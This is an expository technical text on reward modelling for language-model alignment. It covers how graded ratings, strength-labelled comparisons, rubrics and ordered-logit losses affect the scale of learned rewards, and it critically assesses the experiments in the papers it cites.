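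Preferences alone also don't determine which ratings count as good. The developers therefore label each response good, normal or bad, and assign these labels the ratings 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. In the simplest version, the sum for P includes only ratings within the two responses' ranges. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one bad, every rating in the first range is higher than every rating in the second, so moving the good response from 7 to 9 doesn't increase P. To reward such moves, the developers include more rating pairs in the sum, a method they call *Region Flooding Tuning*.

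The three ranges have midpoints of 8, 5 and 2, which puts normal halfway between bad and good. The developers also tried a scale from 0 to 9, with bad at 0–3, normal at 4–5 and good at 6–9. Overall accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 73.9 on the original scale, and they concluded that the method is robust to where the boundaries lie. But the new ranges have midpoints of 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5, so the test changed the widths of the ranges but kept the labels equally spaced.

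Adding the labels had little effect on overall accuracy, which is an average over four benchmarks.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70.4 | 70.3 | −0.1 |
| 14 | 72.6 | 72.3 | −0.3 |
| 32 | 74.2 | 73.9 | −0.3 |
| 72 | 73.1 | 73.8 | +0.7 |

Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of checkable answers but fell on RewardBench at every size. This fits how the developers made the labels. GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, and the developers averaged the scores and divided the averages into three levels. For mathematics and coding, they then checked the answers and relabelled wrong ones as bad. The labels therefore added reliable information mainly where answers could be checked. Elsewhere, they relied on averages that treated the scores as evenly spaced. Human labels worked better. When six experts labelled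 role-playing dialogues, adding their labels raised the overall score on a role-play test from 68.1 to 70.2.

All these tests concern ranking, and the evidence for absolute quality is more limited. Experts picked 100 good responses and 100 poor ones. Even without the labels, the 32-billion-parameter model mostly rated the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below 5, perhaps because the rating prompt describes 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. With the labels, the ratings moved towards 7–9 for the good responses and 1–3 for the poor ones. So the model can separate clear cases on one scale across different prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure. But the experts chose no middling responses, whose place on the scale is most in doubt.

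The calibration test is more informative. A model is well calibrated if the levels it gives an 80 per cent probability are correct about 80 per cent of the time. The developers grouped the ratings into the three levels and compared the model's confidence with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.6 percentage points without the labels in training and 5.2 with them. This is good evidence that "good" has a fairly stable meaning in the model's output, at least as GPT-4o and the human checkers use the word. But the evidence still concerns three ordered levels, and none of the tests measures whether going from 2 to 5 is as large an improvement as going from 5 to 8.

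### A language model's rating as the reward

Developers can also skip the reward model and ask an existing language model to rate each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions in this way. In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, rated each response from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1 and used it as the reward. With no training loss for the judge, the only assumption about spacing comes from the rescaling, which makes all nine steps between ratings equal.

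They compared this with rubrics written for each question. A rubric has 7 to 20 items, such as stating a safe dose, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where c_j is 1 if the response meets item j and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

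Itemising makes the judge's task more definite, but someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose a shortened rubric has two essential items weighted 1 each, two important items weighted 0.7 each and one optional item weighted 0.3. A response that meets both essential items and one important item scores 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. A response that misses one essential item and meets everything else gets the same score. A slightly higher weight for important items would put the second response ahead.

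In another version, the judge reads the rubric and then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This reward, which is still a grade, did best overall. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

| What the judge saw before rating from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
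| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote using a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Part of this gain may come from training that resembles the test, since HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics. But the rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 per cent in relative terms compared with bare ratings.

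The importance labels seem to have mattered little. In a separate HealthBench experiment, removing them from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. This suggests that describing clearly what a good answer contains helped more than using a precise scale, though one experiment with one small model can't establish that in general.

### Differences between raters

None of these methods estimates a rater's severity or thresholds. The networks' input includes the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity, so they cannot correct for differences between raters as rater models do. The methods rely instead on averaging, filtering or a single judge.

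HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and the same annotator graded both responses to a prompt, one after the other. If an annotator marks everything one grade lower, the difference between the two grades therefore stays the same. Comparisons across prompts are less reliable because different annotators graded different prompts, and any two annotators rarely had many prompts in common.

Wang and colleagues also filtered the HelpSteer2 grades heavily. Three annotators graded each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades were more than two points apart. The team kept the three grades that agreed best and dropped the roughly 10 per cent of samples that still had a spread of more than two points. Suppose five annotators give a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Keeping the three closest grades discards the 0 and the 1, which raises the average from 2.4 to 3.67.

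In all, the filtering removed about half of the annotations. Together with clearer instructions, it raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise was automatic, because removing outlying grades always makes the rest agree better. The measure of agreement, *quadratic-weighted kappa*, also treats the grades as evenly spaced, since it penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the codes.

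In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the individual HelpSteer2 grades, including those the filtering had removed. In 24 per cent of pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better, and at least one of them preferred a response by two grades or more. In a sample of these pairs, they found that length contributed to the disagreement in 44 per cent, formatting in 32 per cent and errors in the responses in 24 per cent. Much of the disagreement that the filtering treated as noise probably reflected real differences in taste.

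How much averaging discards depends on the loss. If n raters give a response grades with an average of ḡ, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r-g_i)^2=n(r-\bar g)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)^2.$$

The last term does not involve r, so a regression on codes has the same best prediction whether developers average the grades first or use them one by one, as long as every response has the same number of grades. In ordinal regression, averaging first loses information. If one rater says poor and another says good, half the grades are above each cut. Averaging turns them into two grades of fair, both above the first cut and below the second. If fair is really 70 per cent of the way from poor to good, the response now gets 0.7 instead of 0.5.

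With either loss, an average also hides how much raters disagreed. Three grades of 2 have the same average as grades of 1, 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on combined grades and found that its rewards for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and still by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual grade did not solve the problem, because the model still had to give each response a single number. When they used all the annotations and had the model predict a distribution of rewards, the probability that it ranked a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair rose by 0.16.

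OPRM also predicts a distribution, so it could in principle show that half of raters would give a response 2 and the other half 8. Its reward would then be 5, the same as for a response that everyone rates 5. Its training labels can also hide disagreement, because the developers accepted a role-play label if at least two experts agreed on it, even if others disagreed.

WildReward uses reactions from many thousands of users instead of a trained panel. This variety seems to help, since models trained on the same amount of data did better when the reactions came from ten times as many users. Having more users averages out differences in severity between individuals, but not between groups. If people who ask for code complain more readily than people who ask for poems, the network will learn to give code lower rewards. This matters little when it ranks responses to one prompt, but it biases comparisons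 across prompts. Peng and colleagues present the ability to make such comparisons as one of the model's strengths.

Using a single language model as judge avoids disagreement between graders, but every grade then depends on that model's severity and thresholds. Gunjal and colleagues repeated their training with judges of several sizes. The resulting scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.254 with bare ratings and from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics. The choice of judge therefore mattered about as much with rubrics, where the range was 0.029, as with bare ratings, where it was 0.034, although they describe the rubric scores as more tightly clustered.

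Asking a rater to compare two responses directly avoids part of this problem, since how harshly a person grades does not affect which response they prefer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies ordinal regression to comparisons in which raters also report how much better one response is. It uses the difference between the two responses' rewards in place of a single score.

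## Reward models trained on graded comparisons

Suppose a rater grades three responses to a prompt good, fair and poor. The grades order the responses, but the fair one could be anywhere between the other two in merit. If the rater instead calls the best response much better than the middle one, and the middle one only slightly better than the worst, then the middle response is closer in merit to the worst than to the best. Labels like "slightly better" and "much better" order differences in merit, as the judgments in a difference structure do, so they give more direct information about spacing than grades of single responses.

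In practice, graded comparisons fall well short of a full difference structure. With only three or four labels, most differences are tied with others. HelpSteer2 has two responses for each prompt, so no two comparisons share a response and nobody can check whether the differences a rater reports add up. Only the network relates the difference in one pair to the difference in another, by giving similar responses similar rewards. Raters may also use the labels differently, since comparing two responses cancels out a rater's overall severity but not a tendency to choose strong labels.

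### Comparing and scoring

The argument for asking people to compare items predates chatbots. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) reported seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give every item a number or to pick the item with the larger value in each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For the two tasks without a right answer, rating taglines and rating search results, they counted disagreements between participants instead.

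| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

Comparing was also faster in every task, though part of the saving may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

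Fewer errors don't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison contains less information than a number. Shah and colleagues showed that, as answers accumulate, the estimates' error shrinks at the same rate with comparisons and with numerical answers, so comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough. When they estimated numerical values from five people's answers at a time, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, but made no real difference for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

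These participants did not say how much larger one item was, and the strength of a difference seems harder to agree on than its direction. In Wang and colleagues' graded comparisons, the annotators' agreement on direction and strength together was 0.489 before filtering, only slightly higher than the 0.465 for unfiltered helpfulness grades.

### Strengths set by hand

Let d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) be the difference in reward between the two responses. The usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(d), does not depend on the strength of the preference, so developers have changed it in three ways to include it.

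| Loss | Formula | Numbers, from the strongest label to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), which also tested margins a third as large. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* attributes soft labels to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and gives the four probabilities in the table as an example.

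The developer's choice of margins can matter a lot. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer response A to response B, the rest prefer B, and everyone reports the same strength of preference. The ordinary loss, which has no margin, is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.1. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 raise this difference to 1.8, 2.7 and 3.7, even though the raters' choices are the same.

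The scaled loss leaves the lead at 1.1, because m multiplies every term equally. The lead changes only when votes on the same pair differ in strength. If A's supporters all say "much better" and B's say "slightly better", each of A's votes counts three times, so the odds become nine to one and the lead rises to 2.2. When the network can't fit every pair, the scaled loss also makes it fit strong preferences more closely.

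Soft labels set the lead directly. If all the raters of a pair agree on its label p, the loss is smallest when the lead is log(p/(1 − p)), which gives leads of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 for the four labels. By choosing the labels, the developer therefore chooses the spacing between the strengths, just as they would by coding poor, fair and good as 1, 2 and 3.

Soft labels can also come from counting raters' choices. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines them as estimates of the probability that one response is preferred, for instance the share of several raters who chose it. A label of 0.7 is a measurement if seven of ten raters preferred A, whereas assigning 0.95 to "significantly better" means guessing what one rater's words imply.

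There is good evidence that strength labels contain some information. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* gave the preferred response the higher reward in 80.7 per cent of held-out helpfulness pairs labelled "significantly better", 67.5 per cent of those labelled "better", 60.9 per cent of those labelled "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent of those where the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure. The labels are in a sensible order, but these percentages don't show how far apart they are.

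Using the labels has had modest benefits. In the RewardBench tests by Wang and colleagues, the scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the ordinary loss, while the margin loss scored the same as the ordinary loss. When training started from the helpfulness regression, the margin loss gained 0.3 points over the ordinary loss and the scaled loss gained 1.0. They suggest that the scaled loss uses the preference strengths most effectively. Unlike the margin loss, it doesn't require the lead to be at least as large as the margin. Developers can also combine comparisons with grades. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training a reward model on preferences, with grades of single responses as regularisation.

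### Learning the thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the hand-set numbers with an ordered logit. The model has the same form as the one for single grades, but the difference between two rewards takes the place of an item's merit. Let s = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) be the lead of response y over response y′. With three strengths, the model is

$$P(y \text{ better by at least strength } k)=\sigma(s-\zeta_k),\qquad k=1,2,3,$$

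where ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ are thresholds. Three more thresholds cover the cases where y′ is better, and differences between the two innermost thresholds count as about equal. Training finds the thresholds and the rewards together.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. If y scores 1 higher than y′, the model predicts that 12 per cent of raters will call y much better, 26 per cent better and 24 per cent slightly better. It predicts that 20 per cent will call the two about equal and 18 per cent will prefer y′.

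The formula also shows that the margin loss ignores the upper limit that a label such as "slightly better" puts on the score difference d. The margin m is a hand-set threshold, and −log σ(d − m) is the loss for predicting "at least this much better". The ordered logit also uses the fact that the rater did not choose a stronger label, so its loss rises again if d becomes too large for "slightly better". Under the margin loss, only ratings that favor the other response keep d from growing.

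*Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that the thresholds must be symmetric, with ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, if swapping the two responses reverses the label. This condition means that "y is better by k" is as likely at a lead of s as "y′ is better by k" is at a lead of −s. Symmetry leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six, but it does not constrain the distances between those three.

The symmetric model usually beat the asymmetric one, which the paper takes as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric. They may be, but the HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second responses were better or the annotators favoured whichever response they read last. If reading order did affect their choices, symmetry holds only approximately.

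### What sets the unit

The ordered logit can fail to determine the unit of reward. Suppose the rewards and thresholds put every training pair in the interval that matches its label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. For example, a lead of 1.5 between thresholds of 1 and 2 gives the correct label a probability of 24 per cent. Multiplying all three numbers by ten raises the probability to 99 per cent, although every pair still has the same label.

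An ordered logit normally measures scores in units of the noise in people's answers. When raters contradict one another, they limit how confident the model can be, and therefore how far apart the scores can get. Perfectly ordered data have no such noise to impose this limit. Real raters do disagree, but a large network can memorise most of their labels, so training can behave as if the data were perfectly ordered. In training without any safeguard, the thresholds kept growing throughout.

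They remedy this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ at 0.1 the thresholds rose in steps before settling, and with λ at 1 they settled sooner. On perfectly ordered data, the penalty therefore sets the unit, so a developer who chooses a different λ will get larger or smaller rewards from the same judgments. The penalty may also affect the thresholds' relative spacing, because squaring penalizes high thresholds disproportionately. Anyone who wants to treat the learned thresholds as measurements of "slightly" and "much" should therefore check whether their ratios stay the same when λ changes.

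### How well the learned thresholds work

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares the methods using three base models and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
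| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The symmetric model was best in three of the six settings, and a hand-set method was best in each of the other three. On RM-Bench, the symmetric model was best in four of six. It is the most reliable choice overall because each hand-set method did badly in at least one setting. However, every run used the same random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

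The improvement over the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss was larger with Llama and HelpSteer2. The symmetric model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss. The average lead of the wrong response also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which the paper presents as an 87 per cent reduction in the severity of errors. This second comparison is misleading because both figures are in raw units of reward, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, while the ordinary loss does not limit them. A fair comparison would divide each figure by the same model's typical lead.

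A model trained on preference strengths should also be able to predict them. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, with seven possible labels from −3 to 3, the symmetric model predicted the exact label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. It predicted 60.2 per cent of its training labels exactly, so it had memorised many of them. It did better on HelpSteer3's validation data, where it predicted about 55 per cent of labels exactly and about 85 per cent to within one level.

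The HelpSteer2 figures are less impressive when compared with always guessing 0. Across all HelpSteer2 comparisons, about 22 per cent of pairs have an overall label of 0 and another 33 per cent have a slight preference for one response. If the test pairs are similar, always guessing 0 would be exactly right about 22 per cent of the time and within one level about 55 per cent of the time. Annotators had no option to rate two responses as equal, so a label of 0 means that their conflicting preferences averaged out to about zero.

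The researchers also fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with the three hand-set losses. The best model got 16.1 per cent exactly right and 48.7 per cent within one level. Always guessing 0 would probably have beaten all three models on both measures, so something may have gone wrong in fitting the thresholds. The researchers take the results as proof that thresholds and rewards must be learned together, but this possible fault makes them weak evidence.

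### Robustness to wrong labels

Another experiment seems to show that the method works even when raters misuse the scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that "systematic shift noise" barely affected the results, even when it changed every label. Average RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. The paper attributes this to the learned thresholds absorbing systematic biases.

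However, the researchers added random noise, moving each label one level up or down with equal probability, so the errors mostly cancelled out. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse any preference, and RewardBench tests only which response is better. The experiment shows that small random errors in preference strength do little harm to rankings. Testing whether thresholds can absorb a bias would require exaggerating all of certain raters' preferences and leaving the other raters' labels unchanged, so that a single set of thresholds could not fit both groups.

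Replacing labels with random ones did more damage than shifting them by one level, because random labels can reverse preferences. The score fell to 80.4 when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7 when half were, and 53.2, close to guessing, when all were. Shifting three quarters of the labels by one level gave 80.8, but shifting all of them gave 84.6. More noise should not raise the score, so differences of three or four points between single runs, including runs of different methods, may mean little.

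### Labels that stand for percentages

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the labels a numerical meaning before anyone uses them. The instructions would tell raters that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population think the first response is better, and "slightly worse" means 25 per cent do. The five labels, from worse to better, then become soft labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and training can use every comparison, including ties. By contrast, the developers of Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference but treated the top two alike and discarded the rest.

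The method rests on one condition, *marginal unbiasedness*. If Z is the number behind a randomly chosen rater's label, then

$$E[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x).$$

The labels must average to the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition that Francis Galton wrote about in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

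Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first response. The table shows one way to meet the condition with each set of labels.

| Labels | Raters' answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 20% choose 0, 80% choose 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% choose 0.5, 60% choose 1 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 80% choose 0.75, 20% choose 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The soft-label loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data only its average matters, and all three sets of labels lead to the same reward. With limited data, labels that vary less around the right average give better estimates. Liu and colleagues express this through *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. They prove that this complexity is never higher for graded labels than for binary ones if both meet the condition, which gives a tighter guarantee on performance with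 new data.

The idea was tested by training two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on up to 80,000 comparisons. The Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7 per cent with binary labels, 80.2 with three levels, 81.0 with five and 81.9 with exact probabilities. The corresponding figures for Gemma were 82.4, 85.8, 85.8 and 87.0. Most of the benefit came from adding a label for ties. On held-out data from the training source, the improvement was less than half a percentage point.

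A second experiment kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the proportion of ties. Including some ties slightly raised accuracy on data from the same source, but results on RewardBench showed no clear pattern. The Llama model scored 76.6 per cent there with no ties, 75.5 when half the pairs were tied and 77.5 when three quarters were. When all the pairs were tied, the model learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

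In these experiments, Liu and colleagues took probabilities from an existing reward model and drew the labels at random so that the labels met the condition. The results show that graded labels help when the condition holds, but the experiments used no human raters, so they don't show whether people's labels meet it.

The condition is much harder for raters to meet with graded labels than with binary ones, although Liu and colleagues say it is no stricter. Binary labels meet it if the raters are a random sample of the population and report their own preferences. Graded labels may not meet it even then. Suppose 80 per cent of people slightly prefer the first response and 20 per cent slightly prefer the second. If raters use the labels in their ordinary sense, the average label is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65. The best lead is then 0.6, instead of the 1.4 that binary labels would give.

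The proposed instructions are meant to prevent this by asking raters to predict what other people think. But even raters who know the true share is 80 per cent will probably all choose the nearest label, 0.75. To meet the condition, a fifth of them would have to choose 1. The ox competition avoided this problem because people could guess any weight. A company could test the condition by asking one large group for plain choices and another for graded labels, then comparing the percentages.

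Even if raters met the condition perfectly, the labels would measure agreement, not the size of an improvement. If everyone preferred a response because it corrected a comma, the instructions would require the strongest label for a trivial difference. The method makes Bradley–Terry training more efficient but keeps that model's assumption that how often raters prefer a response shows how much better it is.

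### Ranking the comparisons

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, without assigning numbers to the strengths. It trains the reward model so that the preferred responses' leads in score follow the same order. Strength can be inferred from a rater's own label, the agreement among several raters, or response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

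A slow reader's fast answer may take longer than a quick reader's hesitant one. The method therefore compares signals such as response time only within groups, or *strata*, such as the answers of a single rater. The signal has to be in the right order within each group, but its scale can differ between groups. Grouping by rater also deals with raters who use strong words too freely.

If the leads in one group, from the strongest preference to the weakest, are d₁ to dₙ, the model gives that order the probability

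$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{n}e^{d_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an artificial comparison with a lead of zero. Ranking this comparison last pushes all the real leads above zero. With a single real comparison, the formula reduces to σ(d₁), the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore include comparisons with no strength signal by putting each in its own group.

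Ranking differences is the traditional way to get an interval scale, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite the theorem of Suppes and Winet in support. But that theorem needs a much richer set of comparisons than a training set provides. The unit is also no better determined than before, because if every lead is positive and in the right order, multiplying all the rewards by a large number brings the probability close to 1.

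To test whether a model has learned distances and not just an order, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the *Pearson Distance Correlation*. For random pairs of items X and X′, with true merit u and predicted merit û, it is

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\ |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

Suppose three items have true merits of 0, 1 and 10. A model that predicts 0, 9 and 10 ranks them correctly but gets two of the three distances badly wrong, so the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones is −0.32. Predictions of 10, 9 and 0 give a correlation of 1 because every distance is right, even though the order is reversed. The measure is therefore useful alongside ordinary accuracy but can't replace it.

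In simulations with known merits and artificial response times, the new method improved both measures. It matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Shuffling the response times removed much of the improvement, so most of it came from the timing.

With real raters, the true merits are unknown, so this correlation cannot be calculated exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured accuracy after training on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses. Ranking the pairs by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Response times did not help, perhaps because they included the time raters spent filling in strengths, categories and reasons.

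Raters' statements of strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. MultiPref has only two strengths, "slight" and "clear", and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one was much more common than the other, which left few pairs to rank. The result is still a reason for caution about using such labels to learn how far apart responses are in quality, because stated strength is the only one of the three signals in which raters say directly how much better a response is.

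The success of agreement is harder to interpret. Four people may all prefer a response because it is much better or because it is better in some small but obvious way. Agreement also shows which labels are reliable, and this alone could improve a reward model. Preference strength can also improve the order without giving accurate distances. If A is much better than C and only slightly better than B, B must be better than C, even if no rater has compared B with C.

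## When a reward has to be more than an ordering

Errors in the distances between rewards can matter when developers use the rewards to choose between models, even if they don't change which response to each prompt is best. Suppose a chatbot has ten prompts to answer, each with a poor, a fair and a good response available. A developer who can choose a response for each prompt will choose the good one, whatever fair is worth. But suppose that training can produce only two models. Steady gives a fair response to all ten prompts, while Uneven gives a good response to six and a poor one to four. If poor is worth 0, fair t and good 1, Steady averages t and Uneven averages 0.6. Uneven is better if the grades are evenly spaced (t = 0.5), and Steady is better if t is 0.7.

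Even unlimited data often fit many different reward functions. Under the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), this is harmless for a particular use if all of those functions lead to the same result.

| Use of the reward | What the reward must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | The order of those responses |
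| Finding the worst responses in a large collection | The order of responses to different prompts |
| Choosing between models whose responses to one prompt vary at random | The relative sizes of differences within that prompt |
| Choosing between models that do better on different prompts | The relative sizes of differences across prompts |
| Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | The same differences, in a unit that suits the penalty |

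### Picking the best response

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to be *order-consistent*. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, this means that for any two prompt-response pairs

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

The learned reward is then an increasing function of the true one. That is enough for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

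If only order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison, without looking at the other response. They tested both in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using existing reward models with added noise in place of raters. The classifier generally picked better responses, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Every test involved picking the best of 500 responses, so the results don't show that order is enough for other kinds of training.

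Their condition also covers the order of responses to different prompts, which best-of-N sampling doesn't need. A correct order across prompts is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking models by average reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt can change the order across prompts, but it raises every model's total by 10 and leaves the models' ranking unchanged. And a reward can order every response to every prompt correctly but still give the wrong ranking of Steady and Uneven.

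### Training on the average reward

Developers usually train a model to get a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a poor, a fair or a good response, and τ is 0.5. The trained model's probabilities then depend on the value of fair.

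| Value of fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 42% | 51% |

Adding a constant to the rewards changes nothing, and doubling them has the same effect as halving τ. A developer can therefore correct for an unsuitable unit by adjusting the penalty, but not for the wrong spacing between rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) changes the spacing by training on an increasing function of the Bradley–Terry reward, and reports less overfitting as a result. The same change would make no difference to best-of-N sampling with a single reward.

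Spacing also affects how fast a model learns. Training methods of this type sample responses and make the better-rewarded ones more likely, so they learn slowly when the sampled responses get nearly equal rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the starting model's responses. Suppose that model gives poor responses 60 per cent of the time, fair ones 39 per cent and good ones 1 per cent. Then V is 0.065 if fair is worth 0.5 but only 0.010 if fair is worth 0.05, so the lower bound on training time is almost twice as high in the second case.

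For a simplified type of model, Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be far slower with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward sometimes worked better than training on the true one, because it spread the responses' scores further apart. So the spacing of scores that trains a model fastest is not always the one that best measures the responses' merit.

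### Preferences over whole models

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum use trade-offs like the one between Steady and Uneven to prove an impossibility theorem. They assume a developer has preferences over whole models, where a model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer can compare any two models, and the preferences are transitive and continuous. The preferences also satisfy the independence condition from the theory of gambles, with mixtures of models in place of mixtures of gambles.

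These premises imply that the developer ranks each model π by a sum over prompts,

$$\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

in which r(x, y) reflects how important the prompt is as well as how good the response is. The mathematics is the same as for gambles over grades. We can multiply every r by one positive number and add a separate constant for each prompt without changing the ranking, but we cannot multiply different prompts by different numbers.

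Whitfill and Slocum next assume that the data record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. They prove that no algorithm can then pick the best available model for every possible developer and every possible set of models. Suppose only two models, P and Q, are available, and P is better on one prompt while Q is better on another. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They supply identical data, so the algorithm must pick the same model for both, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

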